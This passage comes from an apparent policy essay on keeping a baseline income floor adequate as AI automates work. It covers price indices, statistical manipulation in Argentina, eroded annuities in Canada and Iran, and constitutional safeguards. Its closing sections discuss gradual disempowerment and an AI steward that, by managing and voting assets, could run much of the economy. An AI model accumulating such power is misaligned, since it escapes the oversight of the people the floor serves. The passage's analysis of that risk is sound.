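The sign Σ means adding up over all goods. The Laspeyres formula uses the old shopping list, and the Paasche formula uses the new one. If s is the share of spending that goes to each good, the same formulas become

Laspeyres = Σ s₀ × (p₁/p₀)

Paasche = 1 / Σ s₁ × (p₀/p₁).

According to the IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development*, most countries describe their consumer price index as a Laspeyres index or something close to it. Statistics offices use this kind of index because it requires only an old spending survey and current prices.

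Suppose that spending in the example economy divides in the same way as income. The average person then spends 5% on land and 95% on other goods in year 0, so the Laspeyres index for year 20 is

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 1.095.

By year 20 the average person spends 10% on land and 90% on other goods, so the Paasche index is

1 / (0.10/20 + 0.90/0.1) = 0.111.

Prices have risen by 9.5% on the first measure and fallen by 89% on the second. The average person uses the same amount of land in both years but buys about 95 times as many other goods, so cheap goods dominate the new shopping list, while land is still a substantial part of the old one. Stuvel (1989), in *Von Bortkiewicz Formulae*, credits Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz with showing in 1923 that the gap between the two indices depends on how closely price and quantity changes are correlated. The Laspeyres index is normally higher because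 people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. When prices move roughly together, the gap is small enough to ignore.

### The cost of a constant standard of living

In 1924, the Russian economist Alexander Konüs proposed measuring the cost of a standard of living instead of the cost of a list. Suppose you buy ten apples and ten pears at $1 each and like them equally. If apples go up to $2, your old list costs 50% more, but you can buy 20 pears and be just as happy for the original $20. Konüs's index compares the least a person would have to spend to reach the same standard of living at two sets of prices:

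Konüs = C(u, p₁) / C(u, p₀).

C is that minimum cost, and u is the standard of living. Because people can substitute one good for another, the Laspeyres index is at least as high as the true rise in the cost of the old standard of living, and the Paasche index is no higher than the true rise in the cost of the new one. Konüs also showed that for some standard of living between the two, the true rise in cost lies between the two indices (Diewert 2021, *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*).

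This justifies averaging the two indices when they are close together. The best-known average is the Fisher index, the square root of their product. But 1.095 and 0.111 are so far apart that their average is close to a guess. More importantly for a floor, both figures describe the average person. Konüs's formula requires someone to choose u, which for a baseline entitlement should be the standard of living that the entitlement promises.

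### A floor that follows official inflation

Suppose that the government sets the floor at $20,000 in year 0 and adjusts it by the Laspeyres index for average spending. In year 20 it pays $21,900, and the statistics office can truthfully report that inflation has averaged less than half a percent a year. But land makes up 20% of the floor basket, so the cost of the basket has risen by a factor of

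0.20 × 20 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 4.08.

The basket costs $81,600, and the indexed floor covers 27% of it, even though nobody has falsified a price and the floor has kept up with inflation as promised.

Updating the weights more often is better statistical practice, but it would make the problem worse. Old weights stop matching what people buy, so the IMF advises countries to update them at least every five years, and many now do so every year or two. In the example economy, newer weights reflect the average person's growing purchases of cheap goods.

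| Index used to adjust the $20,000 | Value in year 20 | Payment | Share of the basket it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres, average spending in year 0 | 1.095 | $21,900 | 27% |
| Fisher, average spending | 0.349 | $7,000 | 9% |
| Laspeyres, with average weights updated every year | 0.153 | $3,100 | 4% |
| Paasche, average spending in year 20 | 0.111 | $2,200 | 3% |
| Laspeyres, floor basket | 4.080 | $81,600 | 100% |

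An index with yearly updates measures reasonably well how much better off the average person has become, but using it to adjust a floor would be disastrous. A law against cutting the payment would help for a while. If land prices rise and other prices fall at steady rates, a payment held at $20,000 covers the whole basket for about eight years.

### Every floor against the same basket

The next table compares the main candidates. The middle column uses the example economy's figures, with land earning 10% of income in year 20. The last column assumes land earns 5% and capital 90%, so land prices rise tenfold and the basket costs $41,600.

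| Floor | Share of the basket in year 0 | Year 20, basket at $81,600 | Year 20, basket at $41,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 100% | $20,000 (25%) | $20,000 (48%) |
| Sum indexed to average prices | 100% | $21,900 (27%) | $11,900 (29%) |
| Equal share of land income | 25% | $100,000 (123%) | $50,000 (120%) |
| A tenth of all capital | 18% | $85,000 (104%) | $90,000 (216%) |
| 20% of average income | 100% | $200,000 (245%) | $200,000 (481%) |

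Halving the rise in land prices halves the cost of the basket, but the same three floors still cover it and the same two still fall short. The capital stake is the most sensitive to the land price assumption. When land is 20 times its original price, the stake exceeds the cost of the basket by only 4%, and it would fall short if land reached 21 times its original price while capital income stayed the same.

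If other prices fell by 90%, a fixed $20,000 would be enough as long as land prices rose no more than 4.6 times. The indexed payment would be enough only if land prices also fell by at least 90%, because land always makes up a larger share of the floor basket than of the index. With land at 5% of income, the index falls by 40%, so the indexed payment ends up well below the fixed one.

### Swapping land for other goods

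Economists would object that $81,600 overstates what a person needs, because she can use less land and more of everything else. In 1996, a US commission under the economist Michael Boskin urged the Bureau of Labor Statistics to allow for such swaps. According to the National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002), the commission's main recommendation was to bring the consumer price index as close as possible to a cost-of-living index like Konüs's.

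The next table applies Konüs's idea to someone living on the floor entitlement. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which earlier measured how easily businesses can replace land, here measures how willing a person is to replace it.

| Willingness to swap | Payment that leaves her equally well off | Land she uses, compared with year 0 | Other goods, compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (σ = 0) | $81,600 | 100% | 100% |
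| Some (σ = 0.5) | $26,300 | 26% | 3.6 times as much |
| More (σ = 1) | $5,800 | 1.4% | 2.9 times as much |

The last row assumes that she always spends a fifth of her money on land, a common simplification in economic models. If her home used 50 square metres of land in year 0, it would use about 0.7 in year 20, less than the area of a single bed. Under the formula, having nearly three times as many clothes, meals and gadgets fully makes up for this loss. The assumption may be harmless when rents rise by 5%, but nobody has evidence about how people would feel after a change of this size.

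Some savings on land leave the tenant with the same floor space. If builders put twice as many homes of that size on each site, the basket's land cost falls by half. The measurement should count that saving once the homes exist and people can rent them, but not a saving that comes from giving the tenant less room.

### Better goods, new goods and goods people can't refuse

When a product improves, statisticians treat part of its price as payment for the improvement. Suppose the cheapest phone that runs a banking app costs $300 one year and $300 the next, but the later phone is twice as good. A full quality adjustment records a 50% fall in price, so a payment that follows the index allows $150 for a phone, even though the recipient still has to spend $300 to get one that runs the app. A floor should therefore use the price of the cheapest version that still meets the need.

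New products cause a related problem. The usual theoretical solution, which Diewert describes, is to estimate a "reservation price", the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product before it appeared. If the reservation price of an AI tutor is $5,000 a year and it goes on sale for $100 a year, the index records a 98% fall in the tutor's price. People who want a tutor have gained a lot, but nobody's rent or food bill has gone down.

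Some new products become compulsory in practice. Parents already need an app to claim the government's $1,000 for a child's Trump Account. Suppose that by year 10 people need a $1,200 AI subscription to see a doctor or apply for a lease. An ordinary index may not include the extra cost, because it records how a product's price changes after the product enters the index. Someone therefore has to add the subscription to the floor basket and recalculate the basket's total cost.

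A floor set at 20% of average money income needs no price index, so it avoids most of these adjustments. It still depends on what counts as income. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that major new products from AI could make GDP seriously ambiguous. If companies gave away services that people used to buy, money income and the floor could both stagnate while people became better off.

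### Baumol's cost disease

Services, like land, may not get cheaper as other prices fall. Baumol's cost disease, named after the American economist William Baumol, can even make them more expensive. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor to perform, however productive factories become. If factory workers produce and earn ten times as much, musicians will leave for the factory unless their pay rises too. Raising their pay makes concert tickets more expensive, although the concert hasn't changed.

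A floor basket that includes care by people could become more expensive in the same way. Suppose such care accounts for $2,000 of the basket in year 0. If its price fell by 90%, as the prices of other goods do, it would cost $200 in year 20. If its price rose in line with average income, it would cost $20,000 and bring the basket to $101,400. The land dividend would then fall just short of the basket's cost, and a tenth of all capital would cover only 84% of it.

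Whether care becomes more expensive as other goods get cheaper depends on what other jobs carers could take. In Baumol's argument, carers' pay rises because other employers compete for them. Once machines do those other jobs, that competition disappears and care could become cheap. But people with a secure income can turn down unpleasant work, so a generous floor may itself raise the price of care. The cost disease is probably most severe partway through the transition, when most goods are already cheap and employers still compete for people. A single index of "other goods" would hide the rising price of care, so statisticians should track that price separately.

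### Do poor households face higher inflation?

Evidence from real economies shows the same pattern as the example, but with far smaller differences. BLS's *Annualized R-CPI-I inflation rate, by index population, 2006–23* puts average US inflation over that period at 2.66% a year for the fifth of households with the lowest incomes and 2.38% for the highest fifth, compared with 2.48% for the general index. After 18 years at these rates, a payment tied to the general index would buy about 3% less for someone in the lowest fifth. In BLS figures by category, housing costs rose by 3.05% a year for the lowest fifth and 2.72% for the highest.

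The inflation gap between poor and rich households can reverse. *Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity* (Gindelsky and Martin, 2025) uses a wider measure of consumption that includes medical care paid for by the government and the hidden cost of financial services. By this measure, inflation for the poorest tenth of Americans was about 0.3 percentage points a year higher than for the richest tenth from 2000 to 2012. It was slightly lower from 2012 to 2023, mainly because financial services became more expensive and rich households use more of them.

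This is good evidence that inflation isn't always higher for the poor. It matters less for a floor, since the price of managing investments doesn't affect whether someone can pay rent. Gindelsky and Martin also assume that every income group faces the same price change for each type of product, so their method can't detect when the prices of the cheapest brands rise fastest.

In Britain, the inflation gap between low- and high-income households reversed within three months. The ONS, the national statistics office, found that costs rose by 2.7% for low-income households and 2.8% for high-income households in the year to June 2026. By September the figures were 4.1% and 3.7%, largely because energy prices had risen and poorer households spend a larger share of their money on energy. The main consumer price index rose by 3.5%.

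Part of the difference comes from how statisticians combine households. The main British index weights goods by total spending, so a household that spends ten times as much counts ten times as much. The ONS's household indices instead give each household equal weight by averaging their spending shares. Suppose one household spends $900,000, 5% of it on land, and another spends $20,000, 20% of it on land. Land's weight is 5.3% by the first method and 12.5% by the second, which is closer to the poorer household's 20% but still well below it. The IMF's manual recommends that an index used to adjust payments represent the group that receives them.

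### Argentina's official inflation

A government can also corrupt the figures. In January 2007, as inflation was becoming a political problem, Argentina's government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. The economist Alberto Cavallo tested the official figures against supermarket prices that software recorded from the web every day. In *Online and official price indexes* (2013), he found that inflation averaged 20.1% a year between October 2007 and March 2011, compared with 8.4% in the matching official data.

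To test whether supermarket websites were a good guide to prices in general, Cavallo applied the method to four other countries. Average inflation in Chile was 3.0% online and 3.2% in the official data, and the two averages were also close in Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela. For Argentina, Cavallo tried a second supermarket, then only goods under price controls, and then an exact copy of the government's basic food basket, but the gap between online and official inflation remained each time. The simplest way to reproduce the official index was to take a third of the inflation observed online.

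Over those three and a half years, online prices roughly doubled while the official index rose by 35%. A floor tied to the official index would have bought about a third fewer groceries by the end. INDEC also used the false figures to count the poor, which hid the damage. Cavallo estimated that correcting the prices raised the poverty rate from 9.9% to 25.9%.

Argentina's government had a financial reason to understate inflation. GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week* (2007) reported that about 42% of public debt was indexed, so lower official inflation meant lower payments to bondholders. Cavallo thinks it more likely that officials wanted to hide a rise in inflation that they expected to be brief, and then couldn't admit the truth. A government that owes every resident an indexed floor could save much more by understating inflation.

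Independent estimates survived partly because prices were collected from abroad, where officials couldn't interfere. In February 2011, Argentine officials heavily fined several economists and threatened them with jail for publishing their own figures. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured the country in February 2013. A new government took office in December 2015 and rebuilt INDEC, and the IMF lifted the censure in November 2016 (IMF, 2016).

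Argentina's current dispute is about old weights, not false prices. Its index still relies on a 2004 spending survey. The head of INDEC, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February 2026 after disagreeing with President Javier Milei over when to adopt weights from 2017–18. The economy minister then postponed the change indefinitely, MercoPress (2026) reports. The newer weights count rent and utilities more heavily. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* cites an estimate by the consultancy Qualy that the new weights would show prices rising 344.3% since December 2023, 15.5 percentage points more than the official figure. A payment tied to the old index would be worth about 3.5% less than one tied to the new. In September, a government spokesman accepted that the index needed updating but ruled it out because an election year was approaching, according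 to Ámbito's *INDEC*.

### A monitoring routine

Most of these failures would be visible early to someone who priced the floor basket directly. A workable routine has four parts:

1. **Publish the basket.** The administrator lists every item with its quantity, minimum quality, location and current price, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.
2. **Price it independently.** A second body, with its own staff and a legal right to publish, collects prices separately from the government.
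3. **Survey what people can obtain.** Interviewers ask people who live on the floor alone whether they actually got a home, a doctor's appointment and the other items.
4. **Fix the triggers in advance.** The rules state which results start a review and what happens to payments in the meantime.

Argentina has shown that the second step is possible. *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017) describes how Cavallo's website published a basic food basket index from 2007 to 2012, using daily prices from two large supermarkets and the methods INDEC used before the takeover. Rents and care prices are harder to collect online than grocery prices. The independent body would need to see signed leases and care bills, since advertised rents may differ from what people pay.

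The survey detects shortages that prices don't show. A rent of $800 a month doesn't help someone if every landlord at that price has a waiting list. Interviewing 2,000 people would be enough to measure a 5% failure rate to within about one percentage point.

Sensible triggers for a review might be a payment that buys less than 95% of the basket, a gap of more than 3% between the official and independent costs, or more than 5% of people in the survey being unable to obtain an item. A review should also start if the list has not been reviewed for five years. When a trigger is met, the payment should rise to the full cost of the basket, using the higher of the two estimates until the review ends. If the payment only had to rise above the 95% threshold, a government could save money by keeping it at 95.1%.

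In the example economy, with steady price changes, the payment indexed to average prices would set off the 95% trigger in year 2, when it buys 91% of the basket. The fixed $20,000 payment would set it off in year 9. In both cases, there would be at least a decade to replace the rule before the payment covers only about a quarter of the basket.

Even with the right index, a payment can fall short if it relies on old prices. By year 20, land prices are rising by 16% a year, so a payment based on the basket's price in the previous year covers only 87% of its current price. Updating the payment every quarter, with prices three months old, raises that to 96%.

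## Protecting the entitlement from erosion by law and politics

A floor can be large enough, well backed and honestly measured, and still shrink because a government stops honouring it. Governments rarely need to abolish a payment to reduce it. They have at least six ways to do so:

- They fix the payment in money and leave it there while prices rise.
- They keep a power to raise it but accept no duty to use that power.
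- They repeal it or decline to fund it in full, as Alaska has done since 2016.
- They narrow the group of people who qualify.
- They impose new charges on recipients. In 1983, the US Congress began taxing the Social Security pensions of single people with incomes above $25,000. It never raised that threshold for inflation, so the proportion of recipients who owed the tax grew from under a tenth to about half.
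- They take away recipients' means of objecting, such as the vote or access to lawyers.

Small reductions add up. In year 20 of the example economy, the full land dividend is $100,000 and the floor basket costs $81,600. If officials undervalue land by 10% and then tax the dividend at 10%, people receive $81,000, which is $600 too little to buy the basket, even though the entitlement is still law.

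### The Robinson treaties

In 1850, the Anishinaabe, an Indigenous people living north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior, signed two treaties ceding more than 100,000 square kilometres of land to the British Crown. In return they received reserves, hunting and fishing rights, £4,000 in cash and two perpetual yearly payments, one under each treaty. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), earlier treaties paid about $10 a person each year, but the Crown's negotiator, William Benjamin Robinson, offered about $1.70 around Lake Huron and $1.60 around Lake Superior. He had little money to spend, and officials thought the land nearly worthless. Chief Shingwaukonse asked for $10, and Robinson refused.

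To compensate for the low starting figure, the treaties included an "augmentation clause", the first to link an annuity to the future value of ceded land. If the territory produced enough for the government to pay more "without incurring loss", the annuity "shall be augmented from time to time", up to £1 (about $4) a person. Beyond that, it could rise by "such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order".

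The government raised the annuity to $4 in 1875, after years of demands from chiefs, and never raised it again. It also owed arrears for the years before 1875, but Canada, Ontario and Quebec argued over which of them should pay, and payments began only in 1903. Meanwhile, the Crown earned a great deal from mining and other industries on the land. By 2017, the treaties had about 43,500 beneficiaries, so at $4 each the two annuities cost about $174,000 a year.

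For much of this time, the Anishinaabe had few ways to object. From 1927 to 1951, Canadian law banned raising money to pursue First Nations' claims without the government's permission. Until 1960, most First Nations people couldn't vote in federal elections unless they gave up their legal status.

The Lake Superior nations sued in 2001 and the Lake Huron nations in 2014. For most of the litigation, Ontario argued that it had complete discretion over any increase above $4. It also asked the trial judge to read an inflation adjustment into the treaties. She refused, because the augmentation clause already dealt with changing circumstances. An inflation adjustment would have cost the Crown very little. If prices had risen 30-fold since 1875, the annuity would have been $120, and it would have included no share in the wealth from the land.

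The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in July 2024 that the increase to $4 was compulsory once the land could support it. Larger increases were at the Crown's discretion, but it had to consider them regularly and decide honourably, and courts could review its decisions. The Court called the Crown "a patently unreliable and untrustworthy treaty partner" and wrote that it had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'" (quoted on the law blog ABlawg, 2024).

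The court nevertheless did not set an amount, because the clause promised a decision rather than a particular sum. It told the Crown, which had broken the promise, to negotiate with the Lake Superior nations. If they couldn't agree within six months, the Crown would have to set the compensation itself, subject to review.

### What the broken promise cost

The Lake Huron nations had already settled in 2023 for $10 billion, or about $334,000 for each beneficiary counted in 2017. Singh (2026), in *Legal team appeals ruling slashing $255M contingency fee to $40M*, reports that the lawyers who negotiated the settlement are contesting the cut to their fee and warn that it will discourage others from taking similar cases.

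The Lake Superior nations claimed about $126 billion at trial and later offered to settle for $35.7 billion. Canada and Ontario offered $3 billion and then, in January 2025, set the compensation at $3.6 billion. In February 2026, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice upheld that figure in *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)*, finding that it fell within a range of honourable results.

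The two governments reached the same total by incompatible methods. Ontario estimated that the Crown had made $2.7 billion from the territory after expenses, in present-day money. It allocated all of that to the Lake Superior nations and added $900 million, partly to reflect tax revenue. Canada estimated the Crown's gain at $11.2 billion, allocated 27% of it and then adjusted the result upward. The judge criticised Ontario's reasoning in particular, but found Canada's good enough to support the award. Both governments appear to have settled on the total before working out how to justify it.

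The two governments largely agreed on the Crown's revenues from the land. Most of the gap between their estimates came from expenses, which were hard to establish because records were poor. After 1945, Ontario's public accounts grouped expenses so broadly that economists couldn't tell which belonged to the treaty territory. The judge blamed the Crown, which had never kept track of the wealth it had promised to share. Interest rates mattered even more. The nations' estimate of the Crown's gain rose from $11.2 billion to $56.9 billion when they used a yearly return of 7.2% instead of 5.3%. A dollar unpaid for 100 years grows to about $175 at 5.3% and about $1,050 at 7.2%.

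Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a notice from one of the First Nations, explains that the six nations that joined the treaty have received their shares, but the money for the others is still on hold until they settle separate land claims.

The augmentation clause was weak, but it gave the Anishinaabe grounds to sue. Treaty 8, which covers parts of western and northern Canada, promised an annual payment of $5 in 1899, and the payment is still $5. Farrell (2026), in *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*, reports that the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation is suing for more, arguing that its ancestors expected the benefits to keep their value.

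### Iran's cash transfer

Iran's cash transfer lost most of its value in a decade. In December 2010, the government sharply raised the prices of energy and bread, which it had long subsidised, and started paying almost every household 455,000 rials a month per member. The payments equalled 29% of median household income, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). *Inflation and the Erosion of the Poverty Reduction Impact* (Enami and Lustig) cites estimates that the payments initially cut the poverty rate from 22.5% to 10.6%.

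The government then left the payment at 455,000 rials for more than eleven years. *Social protection in Iran* puts its value at $45 in 2010 and about $1.50 by 2021. The dollar figures exaggerate the loss to Iranians, because the rial fell faster against the dollar than against Iranian goods. Consumer prices in Iran rose roughly tenfold, so the payment lost about 90% of its purchasing power. If incomes kept up with prices, the payment would have fallen from 29% of median household income to about 3%. Its effect on poverty weakened much sooner. The Economic Research Forum (2018) found that the transfer reduced the poverty rate by 11.3 percentage points in 2011/12 but by only 6.4 points four years later.

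When the government finally raised the payment in May 2022, it was also ending subsidies on basic foods. The poorest three-tenths of the population received 4 million rials a month, people in the middle received less, and the richest tenth lost the payment. Four million rials was about nine times the original sum, but prices had risen more.

The government then narrowed eligibility. In April 2025, Iran International reported that the government planned to remove about 18 million recipients and that payments had fallen to between $3.74 and $5 a person. In January 2026, during protests over the economy, the government announced a new monthly credit for everyone, initially for four months. According to Financial Tribune, the credit was 10 million rials, or about $7, for essential foods. That was about 3.5% of the $200 average monthly salary reported in Arab News' *Iranians to receive monthly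 payment amid economic woes, protests*. By October, the government was preparing a larger food coupon, according to Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026).

| Date | Monthly amount per person | Value in dollars | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 455,000 rials in cash | $45 | Almost everyone |
| 2021 | 455,000 rials in cash | $1.50 | More than nine in ten households |
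| May 2022 | 4 million rials in cash for the poorest | $14 | All but the richest tenth |
| April 2025 | 4 million rials in cash for the poorest | $5 | Fewer, with more removals planned |
| January 2026 | 10 million rials in food credit | $7 | About 80 million people |

Indexation alone might not have saved the transfer. International sanctions cut Iran's oil income severely from 2012, and a government that had promised to raise the payment with prices would still have needed to find the money. But it would have had to cut the payment openly or cut something else. With a fixed sum, it could let inflation reduce the payment's value a little every month without announcing anything.

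There is also a reasonable case for targeting. The Economic Research Forum recommended excluding the richest 40% of people so that the same budget could pay more to those who needed it. The risk is that the people excluded would have less reason to defend the payment.

### Which safeguards have held

A constitution protects only what its wording covers. Alaska's, for example, protects the principal of the state's oil fund but not the dividend. Germany's Constitutional Court has interpreted the constitution's protection of human dignity to include a right to a minimum subsistence. In 2010, it ruled that the government hadn't calculated the basic benefit in a transparent and realistic way. The government improved its procedure and recalculated the benefit, but a single adult's payment rose only from €359 to €364 a month.

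A second German case had a larger effect. Benefits for asylum seekers had not risen since 1993, although prices had gone up by about 30%. Officials had the power to update the payments but had never used it. In 2012, the court found the payments plainly inadequate and ordered an immediate increase of roughly 50%. A similar failure in Canada lasted almost 150 years. German judges corrected this one after 19, probably because they had a standard of adequacy to apply and were willing to set an interim amount.

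**Independent trustees.** Moving assets out of the treasury helps only if the legislature can't easily move them back. In 2008, after a few weeks of debate, Argentina's government took over nearly $30 billion that private managers had been investing for people's pensions. The Canada Pension Plan is better protected, because major changes need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population. A trustee can also fail through neglect. The US government managed land income for hundreds of thousands of Native Americans but couldn't show how much it owed them. They sued in 1996, and the government agreed in 2009 to settle for $3.4 billion.

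**Treaty and contract rights** let people sue long after the politicians who made the promise have gone. The Robinson treaties gained constitutional protection in 1982, and the courts rejected Ontario's argument that claims under them were too late. Most welfare payments have no such status. In 1960, the US Supreme Court held that workers have no contractual right to their Social Security pensions, even after paying into the system for decades.

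An automatic formula removes the need for a new decision each year, but a legislature can replace the formula. Britain used to raise its basic state pension in line with earnings or prices, whichever rose faster, but from 1980 it linked the pension to prices alone. Over the next three decades, the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. Pensioners kept their purchasing power but no longer shared in economic growth, and the change was too slow to provoke much resistance in any one year.

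Universal payments give most voters a reason to oppose cuts. In Iran, 93% of households still received the transfer in 2020, including many that officials classed as middle-income or affluent. Broad coverage may have helped the payment survive, but it didn't preserve the payment's value. People notice when a payment stops, but they find it harder to organise against inflation. Universal coverage and indexation therefore protect a payment better together than either does alone.

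### When the formula is wrong

Entrenchment protects mistakes as well as good rules. In 1972, the US Congress made Social Security rise automatically with prices, but the formula counted inflation twice for people who hadn't yet retired, so their future pensions grew much faster than the cost of living. Congress could correct the error in 1977 because the formula was ordinary law. Even so, people born just after the cut-off date complained for decades that slightly older neighbours received more.

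Illinois has less room to correct its mistakes. Its constitution forbids any reduction in public employees' pension benefits, and many of these pensions rise by 3% every year regardless of inflation. When inflation averaged about 1.7%, ten years of these increases raised a pension's real value by more than 13%. In 2022, when inflation reached about 8%, the same rule left pensioners worse off. In 2013, the legislature passed a law reducing the increases to deal with a huge pension debt, but the state's supreme court struck it down.

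The example economy shows how a sensible rule can fail. Suppose that in year 0 a constitution guarantees everyone an equal share of one-third of all labour income. The payment is $20,000, the cost of the basket. By year 20 the payment is about $16,700 and buys only a fifth of the basket, although the economy has grown tenfold. The supermajority requirement, meant to stop politicians from cutting the floor, would also let a minority block an amendment to restore it.

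Formulas that use the highest of several growth rates can also raise a benefit faster than any of the measures they track. Since 2011, Britain has generally raised its state pension each year by earnings growth, price inflation or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Suppose prices rise by 10% in one year while earnings stay flat, and earnings rise by 10% in the next while prices stay flat. Over the two years, prices and earnings each rise by 10%, but the pension rises by 21%. A floor set at the cost of the basket or 10% of average income, whichever is higher, avoids this problem because it compares two levels each year instead of compounding the larger increases.

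It would be safer for a constitution to entrench the entitlement's purpose than a fixed amount. It could guarantee that a person with no other income can afford a publicly defined basket of goods and services, and give anyone who receives too little the right to sue. Ordinary law could then set the basket's contents and the taxes or assets that pay for it. Increases could take effect after a single vote, while cuts might need two votes with an election between them. A government could still cut the payment in an emergency, but the people affected would have a chance to vote first.

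The Robinson treaties show what else the wording needs. The augmentation clause set no dates for reviews, required no accounts and gave no formula for increases above $4. It also left the Crown to judge what it could afford. A better clause would name the government responsible and require it to make a decision every year and publish its figures. If the government missed the deadline, the payment would automatically rise to the independent estimate of the basket's cost. A court could then enforce a definite sum without first reconstructing 170 years of forestry accounts.

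### The argument from lost leverage

All these safeguards depend on people with power continuing to respect them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that they may stop doing so once AI can do most work. Governments that tax wages have more reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content than governments that live on oil revenue, some of which neglect their people. AI could put every country in the same position as the oil states, because the income would come from machines and the state would no longer need a productive population.

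Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that industrial countries built welfare states to head off socialist revolutions. If robots could produce goods and fight wars, elites would no longer depend on workers and would have no incentive to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as an extreme risk, not the most likely outcome.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anyone wants to harm the public. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can drift away from human interests even if elections continue. Failures in one area can spread to others, for example when companies use AI-generated wealth to influence the laws that govern them.

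Legal entrenchment may have a serious weakness. A court can order a government to pay, but officials have to carry out the order. Today, a government that ignored its courts would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and a police force that refused to act against protesters. Those risks would be much smaller if machines did the work, produced the revenue and policed the streets. This is one reason some people favour giving citizens direct control of capital.

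The Robinson treaties offer some support for the argument. The Anishinaabe had been valued military allies of the British and fought alongside them in the War of 1812. The Supreme Court of Canada notes that the Crown changed its policies towards Indigenous peoples as its need for these alliances declined and settlers wanted more land. The long freeze came after that change. But the Anishinaabe eventually won billions of dollars without regaining any military importance. They relied on a written promise, independent courts and a wider public that no longer accepted how earlier governments had treated them. The outcome is encouraging about law, but it came after most of the people who should have received the money had died.

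### The old, the disabled and people without votes

The most obvious evidence against the argument is that rich countries already support millions of people whose labour employers don't need. They spend around 8% of national output on public pensions alone. In year 20 of the example economy, buying the whole basket for everyone would also cost about 8% of income. Trammell and Ho think such support could continue after automation.

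Defenders of the lost-leverage argument can reply that pensioners have plenty of leverage. In the 2024 US election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with under half of those aged 18 to 24. Most pensioners also have working children who would have to support them if pensions were cut, and younger workers expect to need pensions themselves. Disabled people have relatives too, and anyone can become disabled. These ties would weaken if nobody in the family had a job.

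This reply explains a good deal, but it treats votes and family ties as more important than work. British governments froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020 while continuing to raise pensions, although people on working-age benefits were much more likely to be employed than pensioners. If votes are the main source of protection, people could keep it after losing their jobs, and a majority living on the baseline entitlement would have a strong reason to vote for a larger one. That protection would depend on whether votes kept their force in a country that no longer needed its voters for anything else.

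People who have neither votes nor useful labour are therefore a better test. Rich countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, and several have cut their budgets since. At that rate, each person in year 20 of the example economy would receive about $3,300, or 4% of the basket. This comparison probably overstates the danger, because voters feel less obligation to strangers abroad than to their neighbours. Germany's asylum seekers are a more hopeful case, because a court raised their benefits even though they couldn't vote and faced tight restrictions on work. But most people in Germany had both votes and jobs, and the government was used to obeying judges.

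The Gulf monarchies complicate both views. In Qatar and Kuwait, foreigners do most of the work in private businesses but receive few benefits, while citizens receive generous ones. People evidently don't earn a share of the oil money by being needed as workers, but their ability to cause trouble may matter. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen about $3,500 and more than a year of free basic food, officially to mark a national anniversary. Iran's credit in January 2026 also came during protests. These payments suggest that people can win concessions from a government without threatening to stop work, though they would lose some of that power if AI made protests easy to prevent.

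### Evidence that could decide between the views

Countries that strike oil provide the closest comparison with a state that stops depending on wages for revenue. If the lost-leverage argument is right, public services and political rights should deteriorate as oil replaces other revenue, even in established democracies. Norway is a counterexample, but it was a stable democracy with a strong welfare state before it found oil. In a 2011 study that followed many countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that reliance on oil didn't generally make them less democratic. However, Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil wealth has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. Both findings are compatible with the view that good institutions survive a windfall if they are in place beforehand, but neither study covers a country where hardly anyone's labour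 is needed.

Researchers could get more useful evidence from places where AI removes jobs early, by tracking what people in households where nobody works receive as a share of average income. As such households become more common, that share should fall if people's leverage comes mainly from work, but hold steady or rise if it comes mainly from votes, because more voters would depend on the payment. Comparing citizens with long-term foreign residents who have the same needs but no vote would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could also check whether governments still obey expensive court rulings after automating much of their police and civil service.

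The clearest results would arrive only after many people had lost whatever leverage their work gives them. A country that waited for those results might no longer be able to secure the protections it needed. Acting early also has a drawback, because nobody yet knows which revenues will last or how prices will move. A country therefore has good reason to establish the right to an adequate floor while most voters still have jobs, and to leave the formula for that floor open to correction.

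## Having an AI system administer the guarantee

Once a country establishes a right to an adequate floor, somebody has to administer the floor. In the example economy, paying it monthly takes 12 million payments a year, along with decisions about who has arrived, died or become disabled. An AI steward could do any of three separate jobs: calculate and pay a floor that people have set, manage the assets that fund it, or decide how large it should be.

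| Job | Data it needs | Authority it needs | What a failure would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating and paying | Residents, ages, disabilities, bank accounts, the price of the basket | To send money under a fixed rule | Some people go unpaid until someone corrects the error |
| Managing the assets | Company accounts, market prices, land values | To buy, sell and vote shares | Everyone's payment falls, perhaps permanently |
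| Deciding the floor | What people need and what the economy can afford | To change the rule itself | People have no rule left to appeal to |

Distributing the payments requires the least trust because outsiders can check the results. If every adult receives the same amount, the steward mostly keeps a list of names. Managing assets is harder to check, since a bad year may be due to bad luck rather than bad management. It also gives the steward a great deal of power. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that the line between managing someone else's property and holding property of one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice". A steward that voted the shares of most large companies could run much of the economy without owning any of it.

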